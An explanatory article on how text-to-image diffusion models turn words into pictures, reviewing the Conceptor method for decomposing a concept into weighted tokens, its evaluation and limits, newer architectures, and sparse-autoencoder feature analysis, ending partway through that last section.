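# What a Text-to-Image Model's Concept Is Made Of: Exemplars, Artistic Styles, Biases and Word Senses

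## How a text-to-image model turns a word into a picture

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, both released in 2022, popularized the technique, and much of the early research on how such models represent words used one of the two. Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. No prompt specifies every detail of an image, so the model has to fill in the rest. For example, "a photo of a crane" doesn't specify whether the crane is a bird or a machine, and "a president" doesn't specify whose face the person has.

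### From prompt to pixels

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt "a photo of a crane" into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the decomposition method Conceptor, puts Stable Diffusion's vocabulary at roughly 50,000 entries, including emojis, the names of famous people and the video game Fortnite. Each token has a token embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. The embedding depends only on the token, so "crane" has the same one in "a construction crane" and "a wading crane".

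The text encoder adds context. In Stable Diffusion, this encoder is CLIP, a network that had already learned to match images with captions. It passes the embeddings through many layers, which mix information between the words, and outputs one vector per token. The word "crane" therefore gets different vectors in a prompt about a construction crane and a prompt about a wading crane. But in "a photo of a crane", the other words give almost no indication of whether the crane is a bird or a machine.

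The model generates the picture in compressed form, as a small grid of numbers called the latent. An autoencoder, a network that shrinks images and expands them again, converts between the latent and pixels. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the latent has an eighth of the image's height and width, and four channels instead of the image's three colour channels, according to the textbook-style review *Generative Models* (2026). A picture of 512 by 512 pixels thus shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

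Generation begins with a latent full of random noise. At each step, the denoiser (a U-Net network in Stable Diffusion) receives the current latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and estimates which part of the latent is noise. A fixed rule subtracts some of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner latent goes into the next step. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the latent into the finished image.

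The encoded prompt enters each of these steps through cross-attention layers. For each location in the latent, a layer computes how well each token's vector matches what the location currently holds, then adds in a mixture of the token vectors weighted by the match. The text encoder runs only once, so the token vectors stay the same at every step while the latent changes. Most systems also use guidance, which computes the estimate with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. This makes the images follow the prompt more closely but somewhat less varied.

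One prompt can produce many pictures because the starting noise varies. The denoiser builds on faint accidental patterns in the noise, so one pattern grows into a long neck and another into a steel boom. A number called the seed fixes this noise, and the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same image. Chefer and colleagues could therefore alter one ingredient of a prompt, keep the seed, and attribute the change in the picture to that ingredient.

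### What training rewards

Chefer and colleagues give the training objective of Stable Diffusion as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{P})) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the training procedure added, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{P})$ the encoded prompt and $\varepsilon_\theta$ the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The procedure takes an image with its caption, compresses the image and draws some random noise and a random step. It then mixes image and noise in a proportion that depends on the step, from pure image at one end to pure noise at the other. The loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over images, captions, noise and steps. Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to shrink it.

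An estimate that minimises squared error is an average of the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose (the figures are invented) that seven in ten training images captioned "a photo of a crane" show machines and three show birds. When noise hides almost everything, the best estimate corresponds to a blur of seven parts machine and three parts bird. Once a neck or a boom begins to show, the probabilities shift, and so does the estimate. Without guidance, a denoiser that did this task perfectly would produce machines in about seven images out of ten and birds in the rest.

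The training objective rewards a model for reproducing the mixture in its training data. It doesn't account for how many meanings a word has, penalize resemblance to a real person, or separate what a word implies from what often appears with it. If most photographs captioned "president" show a handful of politicians, those politicians' features help the model predict the noise, and its weights come to reflect them. The model learns the brushwork that accompanies "painter" in the same way.

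Real models sometimes fuse two senses of a word into a single object, such as a bird made of steel. Training sets contain few such images, so a perfect denoiser would hardly ever draw one. The fusion probably happens because a finite network only approximates the ideal estimate, or because guidance has pushed the latent into a region between the two kinds of picture.

### What "concept" can mean

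In research on these models, a concept is whatever a model associates with a word or short phrase, as seen in its images and its internal response to the word. This definition covers three things. The first is the set of images the model produces for the word over all possible seeds. The second is the vector that represents the word, either the token embedding or the text encoder's output. The third is everything the denoiser computes with that vector, from the first step to the last.

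A word's vector and the images generated from it do not always correspond. A vector may contain a sense that never reaches the image because the rest of the prompt outweighs it. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) traces the appearance of two senses in one picture to embeddings that hold several meanings as a sum. The same vector also leads to different pictures when several denoisers share one text encoder, and two different vectors may produce indistinguishable images by different routes through the network. A researcher who looks at a hundred pictures will probably miss an association that appears only once in a thousand.

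The computation is the hardest of the three to examine. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe the internal mechanisms as poorly understood and present a toolkit for studying them. They note that researchers can intervene in the text encoder, the denoiser, the decoder or the guidance, and at any step in between.

Four kinds of structure turn up when researchers take concepts apart, and Chefer and colleagues found examples of each in Stable Diffusion.

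- A concept can rest on exemplars, particular known instances of a category: when they removed the element "Trump" from an image of "a president", the new president resembled Obama.
- It can depend on an artistic style that the prompt never named: an image of "a painter" lost its painting when they removed "Monet".
- It can include a representational bias, a systematic link to a social group or trait that the word does not imply: in an image of "a professor", the element "nerdy" controlled the baldness, the glasses, the suit and the library in the background.
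- It can hold two senses of one word: when they weakened "stork", the structure of a construction crane changed.

### Image systems in 2026

The diffusion transformer, a denoiser with the same basic architecture as a language model, has largely replaced the U-Net. *Generative Models* attributes its success to scaling, since image quality improves predictably with model size and computation. The transformer cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. In the widely used multimodal variant, words and patches enter the same attention layers and update each other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 38 layers of this kind, according to *DiT-Reward* (2026). *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a model that processes text and image in separate streams first, then in shared layers. In a joint transformer, the vector for "crane" changes from layer to layer along with the image, whereas with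 cross-attention it stayed fixed. This makes it less clear which vector represents the word.

Many of these models now predict a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity is roughly the direction that leads from noise to image, and the training objective is called flow matching. The loss is still a squared error, so the argument about averages also applies to these models.

Text encoders have changed more. Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines two CLIP encoders with T5-XXL, a language model. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) instead uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, partly because its representations of words and pictures were already aligned. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses another multimodal language model, and *SeFi-Image* uses several layers of Qwen3-VL because that model handles long prompts, relations between objects and rare concepts well.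 *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) observes that developers typically freeze these encoders and use them only to extract features.

A language model is not automatically the better encoder: *i1* (2026) found that two versions of Qwen3-VL performed worse than encoders from the T5Gemma family. In the same experiment, *i1* tested a practice from Qwen-Image, in which the system places an instruction before the user's prompt, asking for a description of colours, shapes and spatial relations, and discards the instruction's vectors after encoding. The gain was minor. But the instruction still influences the remaining vectors, so the encoder's output for "crane" can depend on text the user never typed.

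Some companies have moved away from pure diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described image generation as an autoregressive process inside the chat model, unlike DALL-E. An autoregressive model produces an image as a sequence of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers confirms that its models before gpt-image-2 first produce image tokens, 4,160 of them for a square picture at high quality. It is less clear how the tokens become pixels. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, used a classification method to infer whether GPT-4o's decoder was diffusion-based or autoregressive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data and safety tests for the company's current models, Sunburst and Flare, but not their architecture. Google's Gemini models also generate images natively, and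 Google's *Nano Banana image generation* documentation describes a Pro version that uses reasoning to follow complex instructions.

Automatic prompt rewriting may be the change that matters most for research on single words. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Prompt Enhancer, a separate language model that expands short prompts before they reach the image model. To train it, the Qwen Team took detailed image descriptions, removed the lighting, texture, layout and background to imitate casual user prompts, and taught the model to reconstruct the full descriptions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on the images that a frozen generator made from its prompts. In *Think-Then-Generate*, the text encoder itself rewrites the prompt and then encodes the rewritten version.

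OpenAI's chat models also revise prompts automatically. In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation for its chat tool, the user requests a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal is wearing the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the picture has a "warm, heartwarming style". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can also search the web before it produces the final image.

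### What the new designs could remove or hide

Language-model encoders have the best chance of completely removing an effect such as the mixing of word senses. Given "a crane lifting a steel beam", a strong language model can separate the machine from the bird, and the vectors that reach the denoiser may retain little of the bird. "A photo of a crane" has no context to show which sense is meant, so even a capable encoder has to pass the ambiguity on or default to one sense.

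Autoregressive generation could reduce fusion for another reason. Once the model has generated the tokens for a feathered wing, steel girders become an improbable continuation, so one would expect it to alternate between senses from image to image more often than it blends them. This is a prediction from the design, and it does not cover exemplars or biases, which an autoregressive model can reproduce as easily as a denoiser can.

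Rewriting a prompt mostly hides how the image model responds to the user's original word. If the rewriter turns every "crane" into a white bird in a marsh, the finished images show one sense, but the image model's response to the word alone may be as mixed as before. A rewriter can also add its own associations. The Qwen Team trains its Prompt Enhancer to infer stylistic cues from sparse prompts, so a style in the finished picture may come from the added text rather than from how the image model represents the user's word.

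For Qwen-Image-2.0, the Qwen Team applied reinforcement learning to the image model, with rewards for aesthetics, portrait quality and agreement with the prompt. The agreement reward penalises images that misinterpret the request, so it might discourage a crane that is half bird and half machine. The aesthetic and portrait rewards, however, might strengthen a default style or face. The team's before-and-after comparisons cover realism, texture and consistency, so they don't show how the training affects variety.

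Exemplars and biases come from the pairing of captions with pictures, which none of these architectural changes alters. Filters may still hide exemplars, however. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists political imagery of real people as a concern and describes a monitor that can block a finished image before the user sees it. A researcher who collects a thousand images of presidents from such a system may be seeing only those that the monitor didn't block.

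The new systems also limit the experiments researchers can run. OpenAI's developer guide lists size, quality, format, compression and background as output options, but no seed. A purely autoregressive model has no starting noise to hold constant, because chance enters with the choice of each token. Without a seed, a researcher cannot change one word of the prompt and see how a single picture changes. They have to compare large batches of images instead, with a rewriter and a filter between the prompt and the result.

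## Breaking a concept into weighted words

Conceptor requires access to a model's internals, because it inserts artificial token embeddings into prompts, sends gradients back through the denoiser and generates images repeatedly from fixed seeds. Chefer and colleagues applied it mainly to Stable Diffusion 2.1. For a word such as "happiness", it finds 50 weighted tokens in the model's own vocabulary that together make the model generate nearly the same pictures as the word does. The list for "happiness" includes "children", "smile", "laughter" and "dream", and the list for "president" is mostly presidents' names.

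Such a list is easy to read, but whether it describes the model's representation of happiness or just the pictures depends on how the method derives the words.

### From 100 images to 50 words

The model first generates 100 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a president". These images represent the concept in the rest of the procedure, so rare associations usually don't affect the result.

The candidate words come from Stable Diffusion's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Chefer and colleagues rank the tokens by how closely CLIP matches each one to the average of the 100 images, and keep the top 5,000. They call this filter fairly coarse and note that some meaningless tokens survive it, but it lets training finish within 500 steps. It also excludes any word that CLIP does not connect with the look of the images. To test this choice, they cite an experiment that used only the 50 best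 CLIP matches. The reconstructions got worse, but the experiment doesn't show what the cut from 50,000 to 5,000 removes.

The code that Chefer and colleagues released has an option that removes the concept's own word from the candidates, which prevents Conceptor from explaining "dog" with "dog". Their example command for "dog" turns this option on. Conceptor then searches for other words that can jointly replace the original, and it will return a list even if the model represents "dog" as a single unit with no parts.

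A small two-layer network then assigns the coefficients. It takes a token embedding $w$ and outputs one number:

$$f(w) = \sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 w)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so no coefficient can be negative. The same network processes every candidate: it receives the embedding of "Obama" and outputs the weight for "Obama", then does the same for "flower". Conceptor multiplies each embedding by its coefficient and adds up the results:

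$$w^*_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(w_i)\,w_i$$

This sum, called the pseudo-token, has the same form as any token embedding (1,024 numbers in Stable Diffusion 2.1), so it can replace "president" in "a photo of a president".

The network lets the optimisation learn one rule that maps embeddings to coefficients, instead of adjusting a separate coefficient for each of thousands of tokens. Tokens with similar embeddings will also tend to get similar coefficients, so related words probably enter the list together.

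Training works much as it did for the original model. Conceptor adds random noise to the concept images, gives the denoiser the prompt with the pseudo-token, and measures the squared error of the noise estimate, called the reconstruction loss. Training on this loss updates only the small network.

A second loss keeps the list short enough to read. Let $w^*$ be the weighted sum of only the 50 tokens with the largest coefficients. The sparsity loss compares it with the sum over all candidates:

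$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = 1 - \cos(w^*, w^*_N), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The cosine equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the penalty disappears once the sum of the top 50 tokens points the same way as the full sum, and it does not favour using five words over fifty. The penalty's weight is only 0.001, but the reconstruction loss also varies little between prompts. When Chefer and colleagues plotted how much better various embeddings denoise the images than a random token does, the axis spanned only 0.0016.

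Every 50 steps, the procedure generates 20 validation images and uses CLIP to measure how closely they resemble the originals. It keeps the best version, discards all but the top 50 tokens, and uses $w^*$ from there on.

### Two ways to probe the list

The 50 words describe a hundred pictures at once, and a single picture may depend on only a few of them. To find out which, Chefer and colleagues use single-image decomposition. They remove one token from the weighted sum, generate the image again from the same seed, and compare it with the original using CLIP. If the similarity is above 95, they consider the two images semantically identical, despite minor changes such as a slight shift in pose, and discard the token permanently. They go through the list repeatedly until they can remove no more tokens.

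Often only two or three words remain, and some of the combinations are odd. One image of a snake reduces to "twisted" and "gecko". Another, on Chefer and colleagues' project page, reduces to "hose" and "gecko", with "hose" accounting for the shape of the body and "gecko" for the head and skin. A camel is broken into "giraffe" and "cashmere", and sweet peppers into "fingers" and "pepper". The prompt "dragon's stormy perch" gives "Pegasus" and "Godzilla". A caption would be unlikely to mention cashmere, so the method evidently picks up links of texture and shape that a plain description would miss.

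The surviving words are enough to produce the image, but other words might be too. Suppose either "gecko" or "lizard" would give a snake its scales. If the procedure tests "lizard" first, removing it barely changes the image because "gecko" is still there, so "lizard" is dropped and "gecko" has to stay. If it tests "gecko" first, "lizard" stays instead.

The threshold of 95 is also hard to reconcile with the main evaluation, where images from the full list of 50 words have an average CLIP similarity of only 86.2 to the originals. If the two scores are comparable (they may come from different versions of CLIP), many reconstructions fall short of 95 before any word is removed. For those images, the procedure would keep all 50 words unless removing one brought the picture closer to the original. The short, striking decompositions probably come from images that the pseudo-token reproduced very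 closely.

Keeping the same seed doesn't prevent every accidental change. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) describes image generators that show how relevant each prompt token was to the result. The study compared images generated from the same seed with slightly different prompts, and found the path from noise to image so unstable that token relevance did not clearly match the visible changes. Replacing the highly relevant "flamingo" with "pizza" changed the whole picture. Removing a word from Conceptor's sum might likewise change that path, creating differences in the image that don't reflect the word's meaning.

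The other probe, coefficient manipulation, handles this problem better because it changes the image gradually. The researcher raises or lowers one token's coefficient, keeps the other 49 fixed and generates a series of images from the same seed. Chefer and colleagues made a sculpture more or less abstract by changing the coefficient of "abstract" in the list for "sculpture". Such a smooth series is hard to attribute to chance. The results for "nerdy" in "a professor" and "stork" in "a crane" also come from this probe.

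In both probes, though, the researcher edits the pseudo-token, and the prompt never includes the original word. A change in the picture shows that "abstract" matters to the weighted sum. Applying that result to "sculpture" itself requires assuming that the sum and the word work the same way.

### How well the words rebuild the images

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 188 concepts. A hundred were random entries from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and 30 were elaborate prompts such as "Rainy New York Nights". The rest were 28 professions, 10 basic object classes, 10 emotions and 10 actions. For every concept, they generated images from 100 new seeds, once with the original word and once with each method's substitute for it.

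They had no direct competitor, so they adapted existing techniques for comparison. PEZ searches for a prompt of real tokens that reproduces a set of images. They used BLIP-2, a captioning model, in two ways. The first was to write one sentence for the average image. The second was to caption every image and combine the words, weighted by frequency, into a pseudo-token. They also used three standard mathematical methods, PCA, k-means and NMF, to split the denoiser's internal activations into 50 components. The model then had to generate images from those components alone.

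| Method | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID per concept (lower is better) | FID, entire set (lower is better) | Token diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 token | 66.3 | 0.60 | 218.1 | 46.6 | 52.1 |
| BLIP-2 sentence | 78.7 | 0.57 | 158.6 | 23.7 | 65.8 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 150.6 | 18.2 | 75.9 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 0.53 | 147.0 | 21.6 | none |
| k-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 132.5 | 21.3 | none |
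| PCA | 83.0 | 0.53 | 130.8 | 19.8 | none |
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 109.5 | 9.8 | 69.8 |

CLIP similarity and LPIPS compare pairs of images generated from the same seed. CLIP similarity measures how well their content matches, and LPIPS measures how different they look in detail. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images. Token diversity measures how much the words in a list differ in meaning, so it doesn't apply to the three methods that produce no words.

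Conceptor's strongest result is its FID of 9.8 over the entire set, about half of PEZ's 18.2. This is not far above the 7.1 that Chefer and colleagues measured between two sets of images from the original words, which is roughly the best score possible. Conceptor's lead in CLIP similarity is smaller, at 86.2 against 83.0 for PCA, with a standard deviation of about 8 across concepts for both. The methods that came closest to Conceptor on these image metrics were also hard to interpret. PCA produced components with no recognisable meaning, and PEZ's prompts contain strings such as "moschbizitalk".

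The reported scores may be slightly too favourable. The example command in Chefer and colleagues' code uses seed 2 for the validation images, and the paper's appendix gives 2 as the test seed when describing the competing methods. If the experiments used these settings, some of the test images were also used to choose which version of the network to keep. The effect is probably small, since there were at most ten versions to choose from, but CLIP similarity was both the selection criterion and one of the reported measures.

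To see which parts of the method matter, Chefer and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the test on the 28 professions. The full method had a CLIP similarity of 87.0 on this subset. The score fell to 78.0 when the optimisation set each coefficient directly instead of using the network, and to 80.3 without the sparsity loss. Lists of 10 words reached 82.9 and lists of 100 reached 85.6, so the exact length isn't critical as long as there are enough words.

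Separate coefficients, used without the network, can express every weighted list that the network can, and many more. If they still do worse, the reason must be that the optimisation fails to find a good list among so many possibilities, and that the network helps it find one. The final list therefore depends partly on the network's tendency to give similar words similar weights, which comes from Conceptor's design, not from how Stable Diffusion works.

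In a user study, participants saw six images of a concept with three descriptions, from Conceptor, BLIP-2 and PEZ, and chose the one that best captured all the features in the images. Across eight concepts and 160 responses, they chose Conceptor's description 112 times (70%), BLIP-2's caption 43 times (26.9%) and PEZ's description 5 times (3.1%). This is good evidence that people find Conceptor's word lists meaningful. But participants judged only how well the words fit the images, so an excellent caption written without any knowledge of Stable Diffusion could also have been chosen most often.

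To check whether the lists are stable, the team generated two more sets of training images for each concept, trained a new network on each set, and counted how many of the original top tokens reappeared.

| Tokens compared | Concrete concepts | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| Top 25 | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| Top 50 | 57.9% | 51.3% |

Eight shared words out of ten is high, since two random sets of ten from 5,000 candidates would almost never share a word. Words near the bottom of the list have low coefficients and change more. By the paper's own definition, these percentages are an average of two pairwise comparisons, although the paper describes them as the share of tokens that all three lists have in common. If the original top ten shares eight words with each of the other lists, as few as six words may appear in all three.

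### From rebuilding images to representing a concept

The experiments support the claim that 50 weighted words can rebuild a concept's images fairly well. The more interesting claim, that the model represents the concept by these words, requires further assumptions. The list has to reflect the model as well as the pictures, and no very different list should rebuild the images equally well. The pseudo-token has to work inside the model as the original word does. Each word has to contribute the meaning a reader would give it, and the vocabulary has to contain words for the concept's parts.

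A test in the paper's appendix casts doubt on whether the word list reflects anything beyond the pictures. Chefer and colleagues gave Conceptor photographs of three objects from outside the model: a particular dog, a plush sloth and a woolly toy monster. For the monster, which they describe as unfamiliar to the model, the top words were "Elmo", "woolly", "Domo", "crab", "Muppet" and "shrimp". The words suit the toy, and Chefer and colleagues present them as a sign of the method's power, but Stable Diffusion had no concept of this monster to break down. The method can evidently get sensible words from the images alone, using the model to interpret them. The reconstructions did get worse as the objects became less familiar, so an accurate reconstruction carries some information about the model that a plausible word list does not.

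#### Many sums, one vector

The mathematical objection concerns the uniqueness of the list. Token embeddings in Stable Diffusion 2.1 have 1,024 dimensions, and there are far more tokens than that, so different weighted sums can produce exactly the same vector. Two dimensions and three tokens are enough to show it. Let the embeddings be

$$a = (1,0), \quad b = (0,1), \quad c = (1,1).$$

Then

$$3a + 3b = (3,3) \quad\text{and}\quad 3c = (3,3).$$

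The vector $(3,3)$ also equals $a + b + 2c$, and in general $(3-s)a + (3-s)b + sc$ for any $s$ between 0 and 3. At $s=0$ the concept appears to combine $a$ and $b$ in equal parts, while at $s=3$ it appears to consist of $c$ alone. The text encoder receives the same vector in every case, so the images are identical and no measure of image quality could favour one list of weighted words over another.

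Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations yield the same pseudo-token, but argue that the network's structure and the sparsity constraint make the decomposition stable, and point to the overlap between repeated runs. In the small example, however, both features allow either combination. Both lists have fewer than 50 tokens, so the sparsity loss is zero for both. A two-layer network of Conceptor's type can also compute either set of coefficients. If $x$ and $y$ are the two coordinates of an embedding, the rule $3|x-y|$ gives the tokens the coefficients 3, 3 and 0, and the rule $3\min(x,y)$ gives them 0, 0 and 3.

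The objection about exact ties applies much more to the sum over all 5,000 candidates than to the final list of 50 tokens. Two different lists of 50 contain at most 100 embeddings between them, and 100 vectors in a 1,024-dimensional space are normally linearly independent, so the two lists cannot have exactly the same sum.

The practical problem is that different sets of words can represent a concept almost equally well. Words with almost the same embedding can replace each other with little effect, which is harmless if they are "flavor" and "flavors". It would matter if a quite different set of words gave slightly different embeddings but equally good pictures. This could happen because the denoiser can generate a convincing bird without exactly the same vector.

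Another of the paper's experiments suggests that this happens. Chefer and colleagues replaced the reconstruction loss with one that compares images through CLIP, and concluded that the method is insensitive to the choice of loss. The word lists printed for the two losses share "smile", "children", "emotion" and "friendship" for "happiness", but only "finch" for "bird". The original loss also gave "teal", "beak", "brown", "dove", "quail" and "sparrow", among others, for "bird", while the CLIP loss gave "kingfisher", "bunting", "bluebird", "starling" and "magpie". For "marketplace colors of Marrakech", the lists share "spices", and the CLIP list includes Bangkok and Mumbai but not Marrakech.

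The reconstructions were somewhat worse with the CLIP loss, so the sets of words do not fit equally well. But the model was the same throughout, and its representation of "bird" can't have changed with the measuring method. The particular words varied, although they were fairly consistent in kind (names of birds, things one sees in a market). The high overlap between repeated runs thus holds when every run uses the same type of network and the same loss.

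A stricter test would be to forbid the top words and train again. If the new list rebuilt the images just as well, the forbidden words would be replaceable. Chefer and colleagues removed words from finished lists, and some reconstructions got much worse. But they did not retrain the remaining coefficients, so these could not adjust to make up for the missing words.

#### A different vector with a different effect

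The pseudo-token is a different vector from the concept's own word, and the denoiser estimates noise more accurately with it. Chefer and colleagues took 100 test images per concept, added noise at every level, and compared the denoiser's estimates when it was given the original word, the pseudo-token, or a vector they had optimised without restricting it to a weighted list of words. The unrestricted vector did best and the original word worst. In one example, when they noised and denoised an image of a nurse, the model preserved the original features with the pseudo-token, but with the word "nurse" it sometimes added a hat or a face mask, or turned the picture black and white.

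They give two reasons. First, the word generated each image from one particular starting noise, so it isn't necessarily the best guide when different noise is added to the same image. Second, the search for the pseudo-token covers a continuous space, which may contain a better guide than any single vocabulary entry. They take the result as evidence that the pseudo-token captures the concept's features, including its style.

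Both points are reasonable, and guidance may be another cause, since the model generated the images with a guidance scale of 7.5, which reduced their variety. A pseudo-token that fits these narrower images could easily denoise them better than the word does. But under all of these explanations, the pseudo-token contains something the word does not. If it steers nurses away from face masks and the word allows them, its list describes the nurses in the sample better than it describes the model's concept of a nurse. An ingredient on the list might then help explain why the pseudo-token denoises better but play no part in the word's own effect.

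#### What each word contributes

A word on the list does not always have its usual meaning. On its own, "link" makes Stable Diffusion draw Link, the hero of a video game series. In the list for "bridge", however, raising the coefficient of "link" adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture. Chefer and colleagues found a similar difference for "coconut" in the list for "palm tree", and described the effect as a limitation of the method.

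This happens because Conceptor adds the embeddings together before the text encoder processes them, and neither the encoder nor the denoiser handles the parts of the sum separately. Each word's effect therefore depends on all the others, so the coefficients can't be read as percentages of the concept. Nor does a list with "link" near the top show which sense of "link" applies. Coefficient manipulation can clear this up for one token in one image, but it requires generating the image again and having a person judge what changed.

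The list can contain only single tokens, so it could never include "palm tree". If the tokenizer splits a person's name into pieces, the name can appear only as a fragment, if at all, which presumably favours people famous enough to have their own token. The authors answer that single tokens can express complex relations through their context, and cite successful decompositions of prompts such as "elegance on a plate", whose list includes "plating", "chef", "dessert" and "porcelain". These examples show that the restriction doesn't have to make the images worse, but the list still doesn't specify how the dessert relates to the porcelain, because that relation exists only in what the encoder does with the sum.

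Some parts of a concept may have no word. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh) describes concepts that researchers may be able to reach by changing the model's internal activations even when prompts fail to produce them. Conceptor would have to approximate such a part with other words or leave it out. It also can't use negative coefficients, so it can't describe a concept as "a throne without the gold".

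These objections weaken the inference, but the lists are still useful. If the names of a few musicians and some clothing words can replace "rapper" with little change to the pictures, then the model responds to this combination much as it responds to "rapper". That isn't obvious, and it gives researchers a specific hypothesis. Testing it requires an experiment on the original word, such as changing the network's activations while it processes "rapper".

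### Newer models and later methods

Chefer and colleagues repeated a few decompositions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an earlier model with a different CLIP encoder and embeddings of 768 numbers. The word lists were still readable, and former presidents still dominated the list for "president". But both models use a CLIP encoder and a U-Net, and most current systems use neither.

The results may not carry over to other models. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a paper on concept removal, estimates how much a concept's activations overlap with those of related concepts. For "castle" and other kinds of architecture, the estimate was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, a larger model from the same family with the same type of cross-attention. If "castle" overlaps with related concepts so much more in SDXL, its list of ingredients could differ there too.

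The same paper erased "dog" from three models with one technique. The erasure worked about equally well in all three, scoring 75, 77 and 78, but the score for how well related concepts survived fell from 93.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 77.1 in SDXL and 35.6 in FLUX, a transformer model that processes words and image together. FLUX has no cross-attention block like the one the researchers measured in the older models, so they could not compute the overlap in the same way. *SAEmnesia* (2025), another concept-removal paper, tested only U-Net models and notes that its method may need changes for FLUX.

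Conceptor would need changes too. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a pseudo-token would need a separate version for each of the three text encoders, and each version might need different words. An encoder based on a language model may respond unexpectedly to a weighted sum of 50 embeddings because it was never trained on such inputs. But the reconstruction loss would carry over easily, even to models that predict a velocity.

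Several later methods still use weighted parts but choose them differently. *CusConcept* (2024) also learns weights for words in a vocabulary, but it decomposes a single image along attributes that the user specifies in advance. It represents each attribute with one token and the remaining object with another. This avoids a list of 50 loosely related words, but the method can find only the kinds of attribute that the user specifies.

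*Concept Lancet* (2025), an image-editing method, builds a new set of candidate concepts for each picture. A vision-language model names the relevant concepts, and a language model writes text examples of each. The method extracts a vector for each concept from these examples, then expresses the text embedding, or the denoiser's output, as a combination of a few of these vectors. A candidate can be a whole phrase, which solves the "palm tree" problem. But the decomposition can't reveal an association that neither model includes in its output.

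*ELROND* (2026) takes its directions from the model instead of a word list. It collects gradients that show how small changes to the encoded prompt would alter the image, then looks for common directions among them with either PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite such data as a sum of a few features. The researchers could check the method against a case where they knew the right answer. They report that some directions have no clear interpretation, and that changing one token can affect how other words in the prompt appear, much as "link" depends on the words that accompany it in Conceptor.

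## Finding the parts of a concept inside the network

Conceptor replaces a word in the prompt, but researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and examine what the word does inside the denoiser. Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which learn features from the network's activations, so a feature can represent something that no single token names. DiffusionPID instead measures how much information two words of a prompt share about an image.

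### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each location of the latent, a layer of the denoiser outputs a list of numbers, the activation. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so inspecting the numbers one at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder describes the whole activation $h$ as a sum of a few features:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\big), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{\rho} s_\rho\, f_\rho$$

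The first formula, the encoder, turns the activation into coefficients $s$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature $f_\rho$ by its coefficient and adds the results. Training adjusts the matrix, the offsets $b$ and the features so that $\hat h$ is as close as possible to $h$. Training uses no labels, so the features need not match anything a person would recognise.

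Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained such autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can produce an image in a single step. The text enters its U-Net through 11 blocks, and the team chose the four that affect the image most. They recorded what each one adds to the activations passing through it. With 1.5 million prompts and 256 locations per image, this gave 384 million activations per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features and used 160 of them at each location.

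After training, each feature is identified only by a number. To work out what it represents, researchers usually look at the images in which its coefficient is highest and describe what they have in common, or have a vision-language model do so. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) object in *CASL* that visual attributes change together. A smile alters the mouth, cheeks, eyes and face shape, so a set of smiling faces doesn't show which of these the feature represents.

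Changing the feature during generation is a better test. To switch feature $\rho$ on, Surkov and colleagues add it to the activation at the chosen locations:

$$h'_{ij} = h_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f_\rho$$

$A_{ij}$ is the feature's strength at location $(i,j)$, and a negative value switches the feature off. In models that use guidance, the researchers add the feature to the computation with the prompt and subtract it from the computation without the prompt. If they add it to both, the two effects work against each other.

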